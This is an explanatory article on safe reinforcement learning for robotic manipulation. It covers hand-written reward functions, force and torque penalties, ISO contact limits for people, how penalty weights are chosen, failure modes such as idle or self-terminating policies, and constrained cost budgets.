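# Safe reinforcement learning with hand-written rewards in robotic manipulation

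## How a robot arm learns from rewards, and what can be damaged

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error: the machine acts, a program scores what happens, and a learning algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour to raise the total score. In robotic manipulation, where robot arms and hands push, grasp and assemble things, an engineer has usually written the scoring program by hand. Trial and error with a motorised arm can damage the arm or the object it handles, or injure the hand of a person standing nearby. Safe reinforcement learning is a set of methods for preventing this. An engineer can subtract penalties from the score, set a separate limit on unsafe events, or block dangerous commands before they reach the motors. Recently, engineers have also used language models to write the scoring program, and it is not obvious that the older safeguards still work when they do.

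### The learning loop

At any moment the robot and its surroundings are in some state: the angles and speeds of the joints, the position of the object, whether the gripper is touching it. The robot senses part of that state and responds with an action, for instance a target speed for each joint, many times a second. The rule that maps what the robot senses to what it does is the policy, nowadays usually a neural network. After every action the reward function, a short program, returns a number called the reward. One attempt at the task from start to finish is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. Most algorithms count later rewards for slightly less:

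return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and the discount factor γ is a number just below 1. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over many episodes. An average is needed because the object starts in different places and each attempt goes differently.

In each round of training, the robot runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, with some randomness in its actions so that it tries movements it would otherwise never make. The algorithm compares the return that followed each action with the return it had predicted. It makes actions that beat the prediction more likely and those that fell short less likely, then discards the batch and starts again. This is, in outline, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and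 Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends as a practical default when a simulator can supply fresh attempts in large parallel batches. Nothing in the algorithm itself distinguishes a block from a finger, so the engineer has to build anything that matters into the reward or into a restriction outside it.

Most of this learning happens in simulation. *A roadmap for AI in robotics* (2025) explains that this is because a simulator provides enough learning cycles, while feedback from a real robot can be incomplete or late. But simulated friction, delays and contacts differ from real ones, and this sim-to-real gap can make a policy perform badly when an engineer moves it to the hardware. Training on the physical robot narrows the gap but takes time and wears the robot. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026)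 reports more than 100 real-world training runs on three robot platforms. Some widely used default settings were harmful, but a set of ordinary design choices gave stable learning across tasks and robots.

### A reward for pushing a block

The simplest reward, called a sparse reward, gives 1 for success and 0 for everything else. It is unambiguous, but it provides the algorithm with nothing to compare until some attempts succeed and others fail. In *World-Gymnast* (2026), a simulated arm's starting policy often moved it in the right direction without finishing the task, so nearly every attempt earned the same score and the algorithm had nothing to learn from. The researchers switched to a dense reward, which gives graded feedback along the way, by summing partial rewards from each step. Writing a dense reward requires knowledge of the task, and *RARM* (2026) describes this need for task-specific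 shaping as a long-standing constraint on reinforcement learning for manipulation.

Pushing a block across a table is a standard exercise. In RoboVerse's *PushCube*, a benchmark task with both a dense and a sparse reward, the arm has to push a cube into a circular target in front of it. An engineer could write a dense reward for such a task in a few lines:

```
progress = previous_distance - distance   # metres gained towards the goal
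effort   = sum(command ** 2)              # squared joint-speed commands
reward   = 15 * progress - 0.01 * effort
if distance < 0.02:                       # block within 2 cm of the goal
    reward = reward + 8                   # paid once; the episode ends
```

Suppose the block starts 20 cm from the goal. Without discounting, a successful push earns 15 × 0.18 = 2.7 for progress and 8 for success, minus the penalty for the arm's movements. Pushing the block back and forth earns nothing extra, since every centimetre lost cancels a centimetre gained. An arm that never moves scores 0.

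Published rewards look much the same. *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pull_cube*, from the widely used robot simulator ManiSkill, defines a reward for the mirror-image task of pulling a cube. Its reaching term is 1 − tanh(5d), where d is the gripper's distance in metres from a point beside the cube. This term is about 0.01 at half a metre, 0.54 at ten centimetres and 1 on arrival. Once the gripper is within a centimetre of that point, the function adds a term of the same shape for the cube's closeness to the goal. On success, it overrides both terms and returns 3. It has no term for effort, force or speed, so an arm that rams the cube gets the same reward as one that moves it gently, at every step where the positions match.

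The designer of a reward like this assumes that the robot can measure the right things. A simulator provides the block's exact position, but a real robot has to estimate it, often from a camera. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that an image can show an object's shape while leaving its mass, friction and state of contact uncertain. Those properties determine how hard a push is.

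The designer also assumes that the weights are right. In the code above, one metre of progress is worth 1,500 units of effort, and the success bonus is worth 800. The designer sets these exchange rates by trial and error, training a policy, watching what it does and then choosing new weights.

Someone also has to be able to check the result. An advantage of a hand-written reward is that a colleague can read five lines of code and notice that force appears in none of them. But reading the code is not enough to determine how the trained robot will behave. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* warns that arbitrary choices of observations, actions and rewards do not generally produce a useful policy. It offers its advice on reward design as a set of checks to use alongside tests on held-out tasks and staged trials on hardware.

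### What counts as damage

A safety rule for a learning robot has to refer to something the robot or a test rig can measure. A safety violation is an event the designer wants to exclude, usually stated as a physical quantity going beyond its limit. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) lists limits on joint position, velocity and torque, along with "force envelopes". A force envelope limits how large a contact force may become, how fast it may rise and how much impulse it may deliver, because a brief spike and a steady squeeze do different kinds of harm.

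| Quantity | Typical damage beyond the limit | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Contact force | Crushed object, bent tool | Force sensor at the wrist, or an estimate from motor current |
| Joint torque | Worn gears, overheated motors | Torque sensors or motor current |
| Joint position | The arm hits its end stops or itself | Joint encoders |
| Joint velocity | Hard impacts, long stopping distance | Joint encoders |
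| Hold on the object | A dropped object | Touch sensors, cameras |
| Contact with a person | Pain or injury | Force and pressure tests before use; force and speed monitoring during it |

The arm's manufacturer supplies its joint limits, but force limits depend on what the arm is touching. A force of twenty newtons, roughly the weight of two litres of water, will not damage a wooden block but will crush a ripe raspberry. Drops are hard to detect because, as Gao and colleagues note, a closed gripper does not by itself confirm a secure grasp.

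Contact makes all this harder than avoiding obstacles, which is the problem most people associate with robot safety. Zhang and colleagues classify pushing boxes, inserting pegs, grinding surfaces and cutting vegetables as contact-rich, because these tasks require sustained contact in which motion and force depend on each other. They exclude obstacle avoidance because a robot can do it without touching anything. When an arm only has to avoid obstacles, every touch is a failure, and the distance to the nearest obstacle gives warning well before one happens. The engineer can add a margin of five centimetres with little effect on the task.

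The arm can't protect the block by keeping its distance, because it has to touch the block to move it. It must push hard enough to overcome friction but not so hard that it damages the block, and it reaches that range of forces abruptly, since the force is zero until contact. For example, a half-kilogram block with a friction coefficient of 0.4 slides under a push of about 2 newtons. If the block catches on a seam in the table while the gripper's commanded position moves on by a centimetre, and the arm has a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, the force can rise to 20 newtons, even though the command is the same as when the block slides freely. The robot may also have to touch the block to find out how heavy or slippery it is, which it needs to know to push safely.

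### Limits for contact with people

An international standard gives numerical limits for a robot's contact with people, but not with blocks. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the second edition of ISO 10218-2, covers industrial robot applications and absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification on robots that share a workspace with people. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the editions in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. The new edition keeps the old contact limits for 29 places on the body unchanged. These limits are in an annex that is formally informative rather than binding, but the binding text now requires whoever installs the robot to measure contact forces and pressures.

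The limits differ by type of contact. In clamping (quasi-static contact, in the standard's terms), the robot traps a body part so that it cannot move away. In a free impact (transient contact), the body part can recoil. The table in DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, allows a clamping force of 140 newtons on hands and fingers and 65 newtons on the face. The gripper manufacturer Robotiq gives the same 140 newtons from the standard's 2025 edition. For a free impact, the DGUV table doubles the limits for most of the body, but not for the skull, forehead or face. Separate pressure limits address sharp edges, which can hurt at a modest force. The pressure figures come from tests in which 100 people reported when pressure became painful, and the force figures come from a review of 180 published sources on minor injury. The limits may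 change, because newer impact measurements have gone to the standards committees for the next revision, according to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*.

A force limit is of little use to a robot that learns of the force only after the collision. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, set out how engineers turn it into a speed limit. They treat the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, the spring being the soft tissue. At the moment of greatest compression, the kinetic energy that the two masses have given up equals the energy stored in the spring. Solving for the speed before impact gives

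v = (F / √k) × √(1/M + 1/m)

where F is the permitted force, k the stiffness of the tissue, M the effective mass of the robot and m that of the body part. For a forearm, DGUV gives a free-impact limit of 320 newtons and a stiffness of 40 newtons per millimetre, and the effective mass in ISO/TS 15066 is 2 kilograms. With an assumed 10 kilograms for the robot, the top speed comes to about 1.2 metres per second. If the forearm rests against a wall and cannot recoil, m is in effect infinite and the same force limit allows only 0.5. The effective mass of the arm also changes with its pose. Zanella and colleagues warn that the specification's shortcut, half the moving mass plus the payload, is too cautious in some poses and too permissive in others. That matters for a learned policy, which may adopt poses no engineer chose.

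*New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) describes a new Class I, which gives weak robots simpler treatment. The moving parts of a Class I arm weigh at most 10 kilograms, and the arm cannot exceed 250 millimetres per second or 50 newtons. That force is below the onset of pain at every part of the body that the underlying study tested.

Under the DGUV guidance, a tester may count a limit on force or speed only if it is a certified safety function, and must otherwise switch it off or assume the worst the machine can do. Gentleness that a policy learned from its reward would therefore not count. The guidance also calls for new measurements after a program change, and a policy in training changes with every update. ISO 10218 excludes household products, service robots and places open to the public. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* records that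 the European Union listed both parts of ISO 10218 as harmonised standards on 7 September 2026, so a manufacturer who follows them can presume conformity with the safety requirements of EU machinery law that they cover.

### During learning and afterwards

A robot arm can break forty blocks during training and still learn a policy that makes no mistakes in use. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish safe exploration, which means limiting unsafe actions while the robot is learning, from safe execution, which means that the policy stays within its limits once it is in use. Experimenters measure safe exploration by adding up violations over the whole of training, and safe execution by freezing the policy and counting violations per episode.

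Simulation removes most of the risk from exploration, because a simulated arm cannot damage real objects, but it does not guarantee that the trained policy will be safe on a real robot. In the *World-Gymnast* experiments, policies trained in simulation on digital copies of the test set-ups still transferred poorly to the real robot. The experiments measured task success, but contact forces depend on the same physics, and there is no reason to expect them to transfer better. When a robot explores on hardware, a failed attempt can damage the object or leave the robot unable to continue without help.

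### The running example

Later sections return to three finished policies for the block-pushing task. The numbers given for them are made up for illustration. A violation here means pressing on the block with more than 20 newtons of force.

| Policy | Behaviour | Expected return | Expected violations per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pushes fast | 10 | 0.20 |
| B | Slows down before contact | 9 | 0.02 |
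| C | Stands still | 0 | 0 |

Policy A exceeds the force limit in about one in five episodes, and policy B in about one in fifty. The table includes policy C to show that a safety figure means little without the return beside it. Zanella and colleagues make the same point about the industrial contact limits, which even a switched-off robot meets.

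## Safety penalties inside the reward

On the task reward alone, training favours policy A over policy B, although A breaks the force limit ten times as often. The simplest way to reverse that order is to subtract something from the reward whenever the robot does what the engineer wants to prevent:

reward = task reward − w × safety term

The engineer chooses the penalty weight w before training and keeps it fixed. The learning algorithm needs no changes because it still receives one number per step.

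In *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019) explain why they preferred penalizing force in the reward to capping the robot's strength. Hammering a nail or turning a stiff lever takes a high force for a moment. A cap on motor torque has to be high enough for that moment, so it allows the same torque during the rest of the movement. A cap on the total force in an episode is also hard to set, because the engineer has to know beforehand how much force the task needs. A penalty still allows high force but lowers the reward for using it, so the policy can use high force when the task reward outweighs the penalty.

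### Forms of penalty

The block-pushing reward already contains one penalty, on squared joint-speed commands. Because the speeds are squared, a slower movement receives a smaller total penalty. Suppose a joint has to turn by one radian and receives 20 commands a second. At 1 radian per second it needs 20 commands, and their squares add up to 20 × 1² = 20. At half that speed it needs 40 commands, but their squares add up to only 40 × 0.5² = 10. Engineers also penalize squared torque and, to discourage jerky motion, the squared change between successive commands. These terms reduce wear on the motors and gears, but they do little to protect the block, because the same command can produce a small or a large contact force, depending on what the arm runs into.

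To protect the block, the reward needs a term for force. In *Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, Nguyen, Kim and Lee (2026) trained a low-level arm controller in simulation to give way on contact. Their reward subtracts 0.02 for every newton of contact force above a threshold. It also subtracts 0.02 for every newton of difference between the contact force and a reference force, which they cap one newton below the threshold, so the penalty grows twice as fast above the threshold as just below it. With a threshold of 10 newtons and the reference at its cap of 9, a contact of 12 newtons is penalized by 0.02 × 2 + 0.02 × 3 = 0.10 per step, which cancels the largest reward the arm can get from the coarse position term.

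A penalty like this limits typical forces better than peak forces. On a real arm, Nguyen and colleagues ran a peg-insertion policy on top of this controller, with a force threshold of 10 newtons. The average estimated force stayed between 4.8 and 7.6 newtons, depending on the hole and the starting error, but the highest peak in each condition was between 21 and 40 newtons. A conventional position controller produced peaks of up to 74 newtons, though the two systems differed in much more than the penalty.

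A soft margin starts charging before the robot reaches a limit. Kasolowsky and Bäuml (2024), in *Fine Manipulation Using a Tactile Skin*, trained a robot hand to roll a marble between thumb and forefinger, using touch sensors glued to a fingertip. They penalise joint position, joint velocity and torque with the same smooth curve:

penalty(x) = 0 if x < 0
penalty(x) = ½ × (1 − cos(πx/Δx)) if 0 ≤ x ≤ Δx
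penalty(x) = 1 if x > Δx

Here Δx is the width of the margin and x is how far the joint has moved into it. With a margin of 0.1 radians, the penalty is 0.15 a quarter of the way in, 0.5 halfway, 0.85 at three quarters and 1 at the limit. It stays at 1 past the limit, so a large overshoot gets the same penalty as a small one. This hardly matters for joint angles, because the control program also clips every commanded angle to the permitted range. Each of the three penalties is multiplied by its own weight.

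The same reward treats grip force differently, giving a positive value when the hand holds the marble with about 1.5 newtons and zero at 0 or 3 newtons, so the hand loses as much reward by letting go as by squeezing too hard. On the real hand, the marble policies completed every run, and the policy for a second task, rolling a bolt, completed 11 of 12 runs. Kasolowsky and Bäuml did not train a version without the safety penalties, so their results show that such a reward can produce a working policy but not how much the penalties contributed.

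An indicator penalty is even simpler, subtracting a fixed amount from the reward for any step with a violation. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one as a baseline in experiments that include a quadrotor drone. It tests weights of 1 and 1,000, a range that suggests how little is known in advance about the right value. For the block, an indicator would penalize 21 newtons as much as 200, and 19.9 not at all. Such an abrupt threshold can make a policy too cautious, so *GentleHumanoid* (2025), which covers the upper body of a humanoid robot, penalizes force only from 10 newtons above the safety margin.

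Huang and colleagues penalise sudden increases in force. They define the impact at step t as

mₜ = max(0, fₜ₊₁ − fₜ)

where f is the force on a touch sensor. A finger that builds up to 20 newtons over several seconds has a small impact at each step, and one that gets there in a fraction of a second has a large one.

Finally, the designer can end the episode when a violation occurs and subtract a fixed penalty. In one of Huang and colleagues' tasks, a simulated block "breaks" at an impact above 3 newtons. The episode then ends with a reward of −0.5, compared with +5 for success.

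### Why a safety penalty is not harmless shaping

Engineers add many terms to a reward only to speed up learning. The progress term in the block-pushing code is one: it should help the algorithm without changing which policy comes out best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions have this property. The designer assigns a number Φ, the potential, to every state, and adds to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ the amount

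F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over an episode of T steps, each state's potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the discounted total collapses to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of every episode, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and that depends on where the episode started and not on anything the robot did. The return of every policy shifts by the same amount, so their order stays as it was. Müller and Kudenko (2025) restate the result in these terms, and add that how much the shaping speeds up learning depends on the algorithm's initial value estimates.

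The progress term has this form, with a potential of −15 times the distance to the goal and no discounting, so pushing the block back and forth adds no net reward. The short program doesn't reset the potential at the end, so a half-finished push keeps its reward. The full guarantee would require that reset. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other addition, apart from rescaling the reward, can make a worse policy score highest unless one assumes more about the task. They traced some well-known bugs to such additions. In one, a simulated cyclist received a bonus for progress towards the goal, with no matching penalty for moving away, and learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus indefinitely.

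A safety penalty is meant to change which policy is best, so it can't take the form of potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. If an engineer used the negative of the contact force as the potential, the arm would lose reward as the force rose and regain it as the force fell. Crushing the block and then letting go would therefore carry no net penalty. The "max" in Huang and colleagues' definition of impact makes the penalty effective by preventing the arm from regaining that reward. However, the shaping theorem then no longer applies, so nothing guarantees that the best policy under the new reward still does the task. The engineer has to check this by calculation or experiment.

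### Choosing the weight

For the running example the calculation is short. Let the safety term be 1 for each violation. A policy with expected return R and V expected violations per episode then scores R − wV. Policy B beats policy A when

9 − 0.02w > 10 − 0.20w

which means w > 1/0.18, or about 5.6. The upper end is far away. B still beats standing still until 0.02w reaches 9, at a weight of 450. In the table, the last column is a policy at an early stage of training, which moves the block a little (return 0.5) and presses too hard in 30% of episodes.

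| Penalty weight | A, fast | B, gentle | C, stands still | Early learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 9.8 | 8.98 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 9.4 | 8.94 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 6 | 8.8 | 8.88 | 0 | −1.3 |
| 60 | −2.0 | 7.8 | 0 | −17.5 |
| 500 | −90 | −1.0 | 0 | −149.5 |

The engineer has to choose the penalty weight before training A and B, without the returns and violation rates in the first three columns. Given those figures, any weight between 6 and 450 would work. At a weight of 6, though, B leads by less than 0.1, which ordinary variation between training runs could easily hide.

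The effect of the safety weight also depends on the rest of the reward. If a colleague doubles every task term, the threshold doubles to about 11, and a weight of 6 selects the fast policy again even though the safety term hasn't changed. Every further penalty adds another trade-off to set. The published weights in *GentleHumanoid* range from 0.0005 for joint velocity to 10 for the time the feet spend in the air. Each weight multiplies a quantity in its own units, so the weights alone don't determine which term will dominate.

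There is also no formula for converting an acceptable violation rate into a penalty weight. An engineer who can tolerate one hard press in fifty episodes has to choose a weight, train the policy, count the violations and try again.

### Policies that learn to do nothing

The early learner in the last column scores 0.5 − 0.3w, which falls below zero once the weight w exceeds about 1.7. Standing still scores zero, so at any weight high enough to favour B over A, the early learner would score higher by not moving.

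Movements that bring the gripper to the block lead, on average, to a lower return than movements that don't, so the training algorithm makes them less likely. As contact becomes rarer, the robot collects less experience of it, including the occasional gentle push that would have been rewarded. Eventually the policy avoids the block, incurs no penalty, and has no data for learning anything better. A few lucky pushes early on may be enough to prevent this, but the risk exists even though policy B, at 8.88, is far better than doing nothing.

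Huang and colleagues trained a simulated five-fingered Shadow hand with a reward of 1 for pressing a block with more than 5 newtons of force. With this task reward alone, the policies learned quickly but hit the block hard. When the researchers added only a penalty for impact, the policies avoided all contact. Combining the task reward with the impact penalty also failed on the physical hand.

The penalty had not made the task unprofitable. For an impact of m newtons at one fingertip, it subtracts

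m / (1 + e^(−2(m − 2)))

Going from 0 to 5 newtons in a single step therefore incurs a penalty of about 5, five times the reward for success. Building up the same force in ten steps of half a newton, which takes half a second, incurs a total penalty of 0.24 and leaves a net reward of about 0.76. The best policy under the penalised reward is to press the block gently, but the policies never learned to do this because they incurred the penalty before they had collected the reward. Checking only whether the best policy was acceptable would not have revealed this problem.

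Adding a reward for curiosity about the penalty fixed this. Five neural networks learned to predict the penalty for each action, and the hand earned a bonus when the prediction was wrong, mainly where the penalty was small. This rewarded light, unfamiliar touches. The simulated hand then learned the task as fast as it had without any penalty, and with gentler impacts. A more general bonus for surprising movements of any kind did not help, because the hand explored unusual finger positions and still touched little.

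A lump-sum penalty can also keep a policy from learning the task. On the breakable block, simulated policies that received only the task reward, which included −0.5 for breaking the block, never learned to press it. If a fraction p of early contacts succeeds, earning 5 each, and the rest break the block, the average contact earns 5p − 0.5(1 − p), which is negative when p is below one in eleven. An untrained policy will stay below that success rate for some time, because it has to reach 5 newtons without the force ever jumping by more than 3. Policies with both the graded impact penalty and the curiosity bonus did learn to press the block. Unlike the lump sum, the graded penalty distinguishes between contacts that don't break the block.

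Another remedy is to make sure the robot succeeds early. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* started its penalised quadrotor policy from one that could already follow its path, to avoid poor initial exploration. An engineer could also begin with a low penalty weight and raise it as the policy improves. At a weight of 1, the early learner in the table still scores 0.2, so the reward still encourages it to attempt the task. However, violations then carry the smallest penalty when they are most frequent. That is acceptable in a simulator, but on hardware it defeats much of the penalty's purpose.

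### Ending the episode to stop the losses

Standing still is a good strategy only when it incurs no penalty. Many rewards subtract a penalty at every step, either a fixed amount to encourage speed or an amount that grows with the remaining distance to the goal, so a motionless arm also loses reward. If a safety violation ends the episode, it also stops these penalties, and committing the violation can then yield the highest return.

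Suppose an episode of block pushing lasts up to 200 steps, each step subtracts 0.05 from the reward, and pressing too hard ends the episode with a penalty of 5. Early in training, a policy that can't yet reach the goal and never presses too hard loses 200 × 0.05 = 10. One that presses too hard at the tenth step loses only 0.5 + 5 = 5.5. Without discounting, the algorithm will reinforce pressing too hard, which the designer meant the penalty to prevent.

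In general, if each step carries a penalty of c and n steps remain, the agent gains by ending the episode whenever the one-time penalty for doing so is smaller than the total step penalties it avoids. With discounting, that total is c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), which never exceeds c/(1 − γ). At a discount factor of 0.99, the limit in this example is 0.05/0.01 = 5, so any one-time penalty above 5 removes the incentive to end the episode early, however long the episode is. Without discounting, the one-time penalty has to exceed the full 10. But a larger one-time penalty also gives the agent a stronger reason to stay away from the block, which brings back the first problem. In this example, removing the per-step penalty avoids the conflict.

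When every good step adds reward, the robot has an incentive to keep the episode going. In Kasolowsky and Bäuml's experiment, the episode ends when the hand drops the marble, and the hand loses the reward it would have received for position and grip in the remaining time. Dropping the marble therefore lowers the total reward even without a separate penalty. Their program also restarts the simulation after six seconds, but does not tell the algorithm that the episode has ended. Otherwise the algorithm would treat running out of time like dropping the marble, as a point after which no more reward is available.

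The arithmetic shows when ending an episode early would earn more reward, but not how often trained arms do it. The closest observation comes from a study of force control, in which some policies kept getting stuck on episodes that a collision had cut short. The researchers attributed this to the policies not having learned that collisions were bad, and did not report that ending early earned more reward.

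### When a penalty speeds up learning

*Learning Force Control for Contact-rich Manipulation Tasks with Rigid Position-controlled Robots* (Beltran-Hernandez, Petit and colleagues, 2020) is the clearest case of a penalty helping. Most industrial arms are rigid and push as hard as necessary to reach the commanded position, which makes contact risky. In this study, a policy corrected the arm's path 20 times a second while adjusting the settings of an underlying force controller. The researchers compared eight versions, which differed in the type of controller and in how many settings the policy could adjust.

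The simulated test task was to insert a square peg into a hole with 1 millimetre of clearance. An episode ended if there was a collision, defined as exceeding a maximum contact force in any direction. The reward favoured closeness to the goal, small actions and low contact force, and subtracted a small amount for every step. It also included +200 for finishing and −10 for a safety violation, both scaled by a common weight. Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues trained every version three times for 50,000 steps, then repeated the whole experiment with the −10 replaced by 0.

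With the penalty, policies reached a return of 100 by about 12,000 steps. Without it, they needed as many as 20,000. The comparison if anything understates the benefit, because the returns in the first group already include the deductions for violations. Collisions during training fell in all eight versions:

| Controller and version | Collisions without penalty | Collisions with penalty | Reduction |
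|---|---|---|---|
| Admittance, A-8 | 455 | 326 | 28% |
| Admittance, A-13 | 408 | 350 | 14% |
| Admittance, A-13pd | 462 | 300 | 35% |
| Admittance, A-18 | 457 | 451 | 1% |
| Parallel, P-9 | 369 | 187 | 49% |
| Parallel, P-14 | 206 | 121 | 41% |
| Parallel, P-19 | 392 | 183 | 53% |
| Parallel, P-24 | 337 | 219 | 35% |

(The number in each name is the count of values the policy controls. The paper itself gives larger percentages, up to 115%, because it divides by the lower, penalised count.)

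A penalty helped here but stopped Huang and colleagues' hand from learning at all, most likely because the peg-inserting arm reached the task reward sooner. The arm was given the hole's location, and a simple built-in controller already pulled it there, so it made progress even at the start of training. The reward for finishing was also twenty times the penalty. Standing still was therefore never the best available option, and the −10 helped the arm learn which approaches to the hole to give up. The hand had to find its only positive reward by chance, through contacts that each incurred a penalty.

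The penalty reduced collisions, but the simulated arm still collided between 121 and 451 times per training session. Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues then trained the two best versions on a physical arm, for 20,000 steps at a time. An additional safeguard rejected commands that the arm could not carry out or that required too high a joint speed. Fitting a metal ring onto a bolt still produced an average of 34 collisions per session with one version and 45 with the other. A second assembly task, in which the parts gave way slightly, produced 4 and 26. The study tried only one size of penalty, so it doesn't show whether a larger one would have prevented more collisions or stalled the learning.

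### Violations before the first correction

No penalty could have prevented some of those collisions, because a penalty changes behaviour only after the robot has carried out a bad action. The force has to exceed the limit and reduce the reward before the algorithm can lower the probability of that action. The delay is longer with an algorithm such as PPO, which collects a whole batch of episodes between updates. If the early learner from the running example runs 100 episodes per batch, it presses too hard about 30 times before the first correction, whether the penalty weight is 6 or 6,000.

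Corrections also depend on how often the event happens. Policy B violates the limit in one episode out of fifty, so a batch of fifty episodes has a 36% chance of containing no violation for the algorithm to learn from. For an event that occurs once in 10,000 episodes, a training run of 1,000 episodes has a 90% chance of never including it. Making the penalty enormous doesn't help in that case, because the penalty is never applied.

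In *MoDem-V2*, Lancaster, Hansen and colleagues (2023) tested a safety penalty. They started with an existing system, MoDem, in which a robot copies ten demonstrations of a task, learns to predict the consequences of its actions from camera images, and then uses those predictions to plan while it keeps learning. On a real arm that had to push a block up a slope, MoDem triggered a safety fault within the first two episodes of exploration.

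In simulation, a safety violation meant exceeding the manufacturer's torque limits or pressing with more than 100 newtons. On the real robot, it meant a hardware fault that required a person to step in. Researchers added a penalty for high torque to MoDem's reward and varied its weight over three orders of magnitude on four simulated tasks: pushing on a flat surface, pushing up a slope, picking from a bin, and turning a bottle upright in the hand. The penalty helped reduce torque later in training, but it didn't prevent a large spike when the robot began to act on its own plans. Overall safety was very similar to the original system's. On the bottle task, the hardest of the four, the penalty prevented any learning.

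The penalty covered only torque, but the researchers also counted contact-force violations. A penalty on both would have faced the same difficulty, because violations spiked before the robot had experienced any penalty.

What reduced the spike was a change in how the robot explores. MoDem considered actions from the whole range of possible movements, including many that its predictions had never covered, and it often picked bad ones because the predictions were too optimistic. Lancaster and colleagues made three changes:

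- The robot considers only actions that its learned policy suggests, which keeps it near the demonstrated movements at first.
- Control passes gradually from the copied policy to the planner, over 25,000 or 100,000 steps depending on the task.
- Five separate networks estimate how good each plan is, and the planner subtracts ten times their spread from their average, so a plan on which they disagree looks bad.

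With all three changes, the robot generally committed far fewer violations in simulation than MoDem throughout training, and it learned at least as fast. The first and third changes were unreliable on their own, since each led to more violations than the original system in the bin-picking task. With about two hours of training data or less, the physical robot learned all four tasks and clearly outperformed the policy it had copied. Without changing the reward, the three changes made a dangerous action less likely before the robot had tried it, which a penalty cannot do.

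*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a newer method. Before the robot starts to practise, a model is trained on examples of failure. During practice, the model predicts whether the next few steps will end in a failure, and if so a separate recovery policy takes over. On three tasks with a real arm, including pushing a fragile object past a wall, this cut failures during training by an average of 73.1% compared with a system that had no safeguards. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the method compares with a penalty. The method also required someone to spend 30 to 60 minutes per task steering the robot by hand through successes, failures and recoveries.

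*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) compared three methods: soft actor-critic, which is a standard learning algorithm; the same algorithm with a fixed penalty for unsafe events; and a new system that estimates the risk of each action beforehand and switches to a recovery policy if the risk is high or the estimate is unreliable. Two tasks were simulated: pulling the middle block out of a stack of three, and placing a nut on a peg. In the third, a real arm inserted a USB connector, and touching protected parts of the circuit board or pressing too hard counted as unsafe. The table gives the average number of unsafe events over a whole training run, with the final policy's success rate in brackets.

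| Task | No penalty | Fixed penalty | Check before each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block from stack (simulated) | 298 (63%) | 281 (71%) | 154 (81%) |
| Nut on peg (simulated) | 467 (49%) | 410 (55%) | 310 (67%) |
| USB insertion (real) | 49 (61%) | 37 (70%) | 15 (83%) |

The penalty reduced unsafe events by 6%, 12% and 24% in the three tasks, and success rates rose in all of them, much as they had in the peg-insertion study six years earlier. Checking actions in advance reduced unsafe events by much more. The system that did this also learned from 50 demonstrations, which might explain part of its advantage. They don't explain all of it, because the same learning set-up without the check had 56 unsafe events on the USB task.

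Shithil and Liu conclude that fixed penalties are insufficient for this kind of task. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, since they tested only one penalised version and don't state its weight. Another weight might have done better. Testing each new weight on the real arm would take nine hours under their procedure of three three-hour sessions and, at the rate they measured, would cause more than a hundred further unsafe events.

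## Cost budgets in place of penalty weights

With a cost budget, the engineer states an acceptable violation rate, such as one hard press in ten episodes. The algorithm then searches for the penalty weight, which the engineer would otherwise have to find by trial and error.

### Two signals and a limit

At every step the simulator or robot now returns two numbers. The reward covers only the task. The safety cost covers only what the engineer wants to prevent, for instance 1 if the force on the block exceeds 20 newtons and 0 otherwise. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is the problem of finding the policy π that solves

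maximise R(π) subject to V(π) ≤ d

where R(π) is the expected return, V(π) is the expected total safety cost of an episode and d is the cost budget. An engineer who cares about both force and torque can define two cost signals with a budget for each.

Most papers discount the cost in the same way as the reward. At a discount factor of 0.99, a violation at step 100 then counts as 0.37 of a violation, so the budget allows more violations late in a long episode. The running example counts every violation in full.

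Suppose the budget is 0.10 violations per episode. Policy A returns 10 but has 0.20 violations, twice the budget. Policy B returns 9 and uses only a fifth of the budget. The robot can do better than B by choosing at random between the two before each episode. If it runs A in a fraction p of episodes, it meets the budget exactly when

0.20p + 0.02(1 − p) = 0.10

which gives p = 4/9, or about 44%. The expected return is then 10 × 0.444 + 9 × 0.556 = 9.44, and no other mixture of A, B and C within the budget returns more.

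For small problems, this calculation has a general version. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, write the CMDP as a linear programme whose unknowns are how often the robot is in each state and takes each action there. Return and cost are both weighted sums of those frequencies, so a standard solver can find the best policy. A robot arm has far too many combinations of joint angles, speeds and forces for this method, which also requires an exact model of what each action does, so the arm has to learn its policy instead.

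### How training finds the weight

Lagrangian methods turn the limit back into a penalty. They combine return and cost in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ × (V(π) − d)

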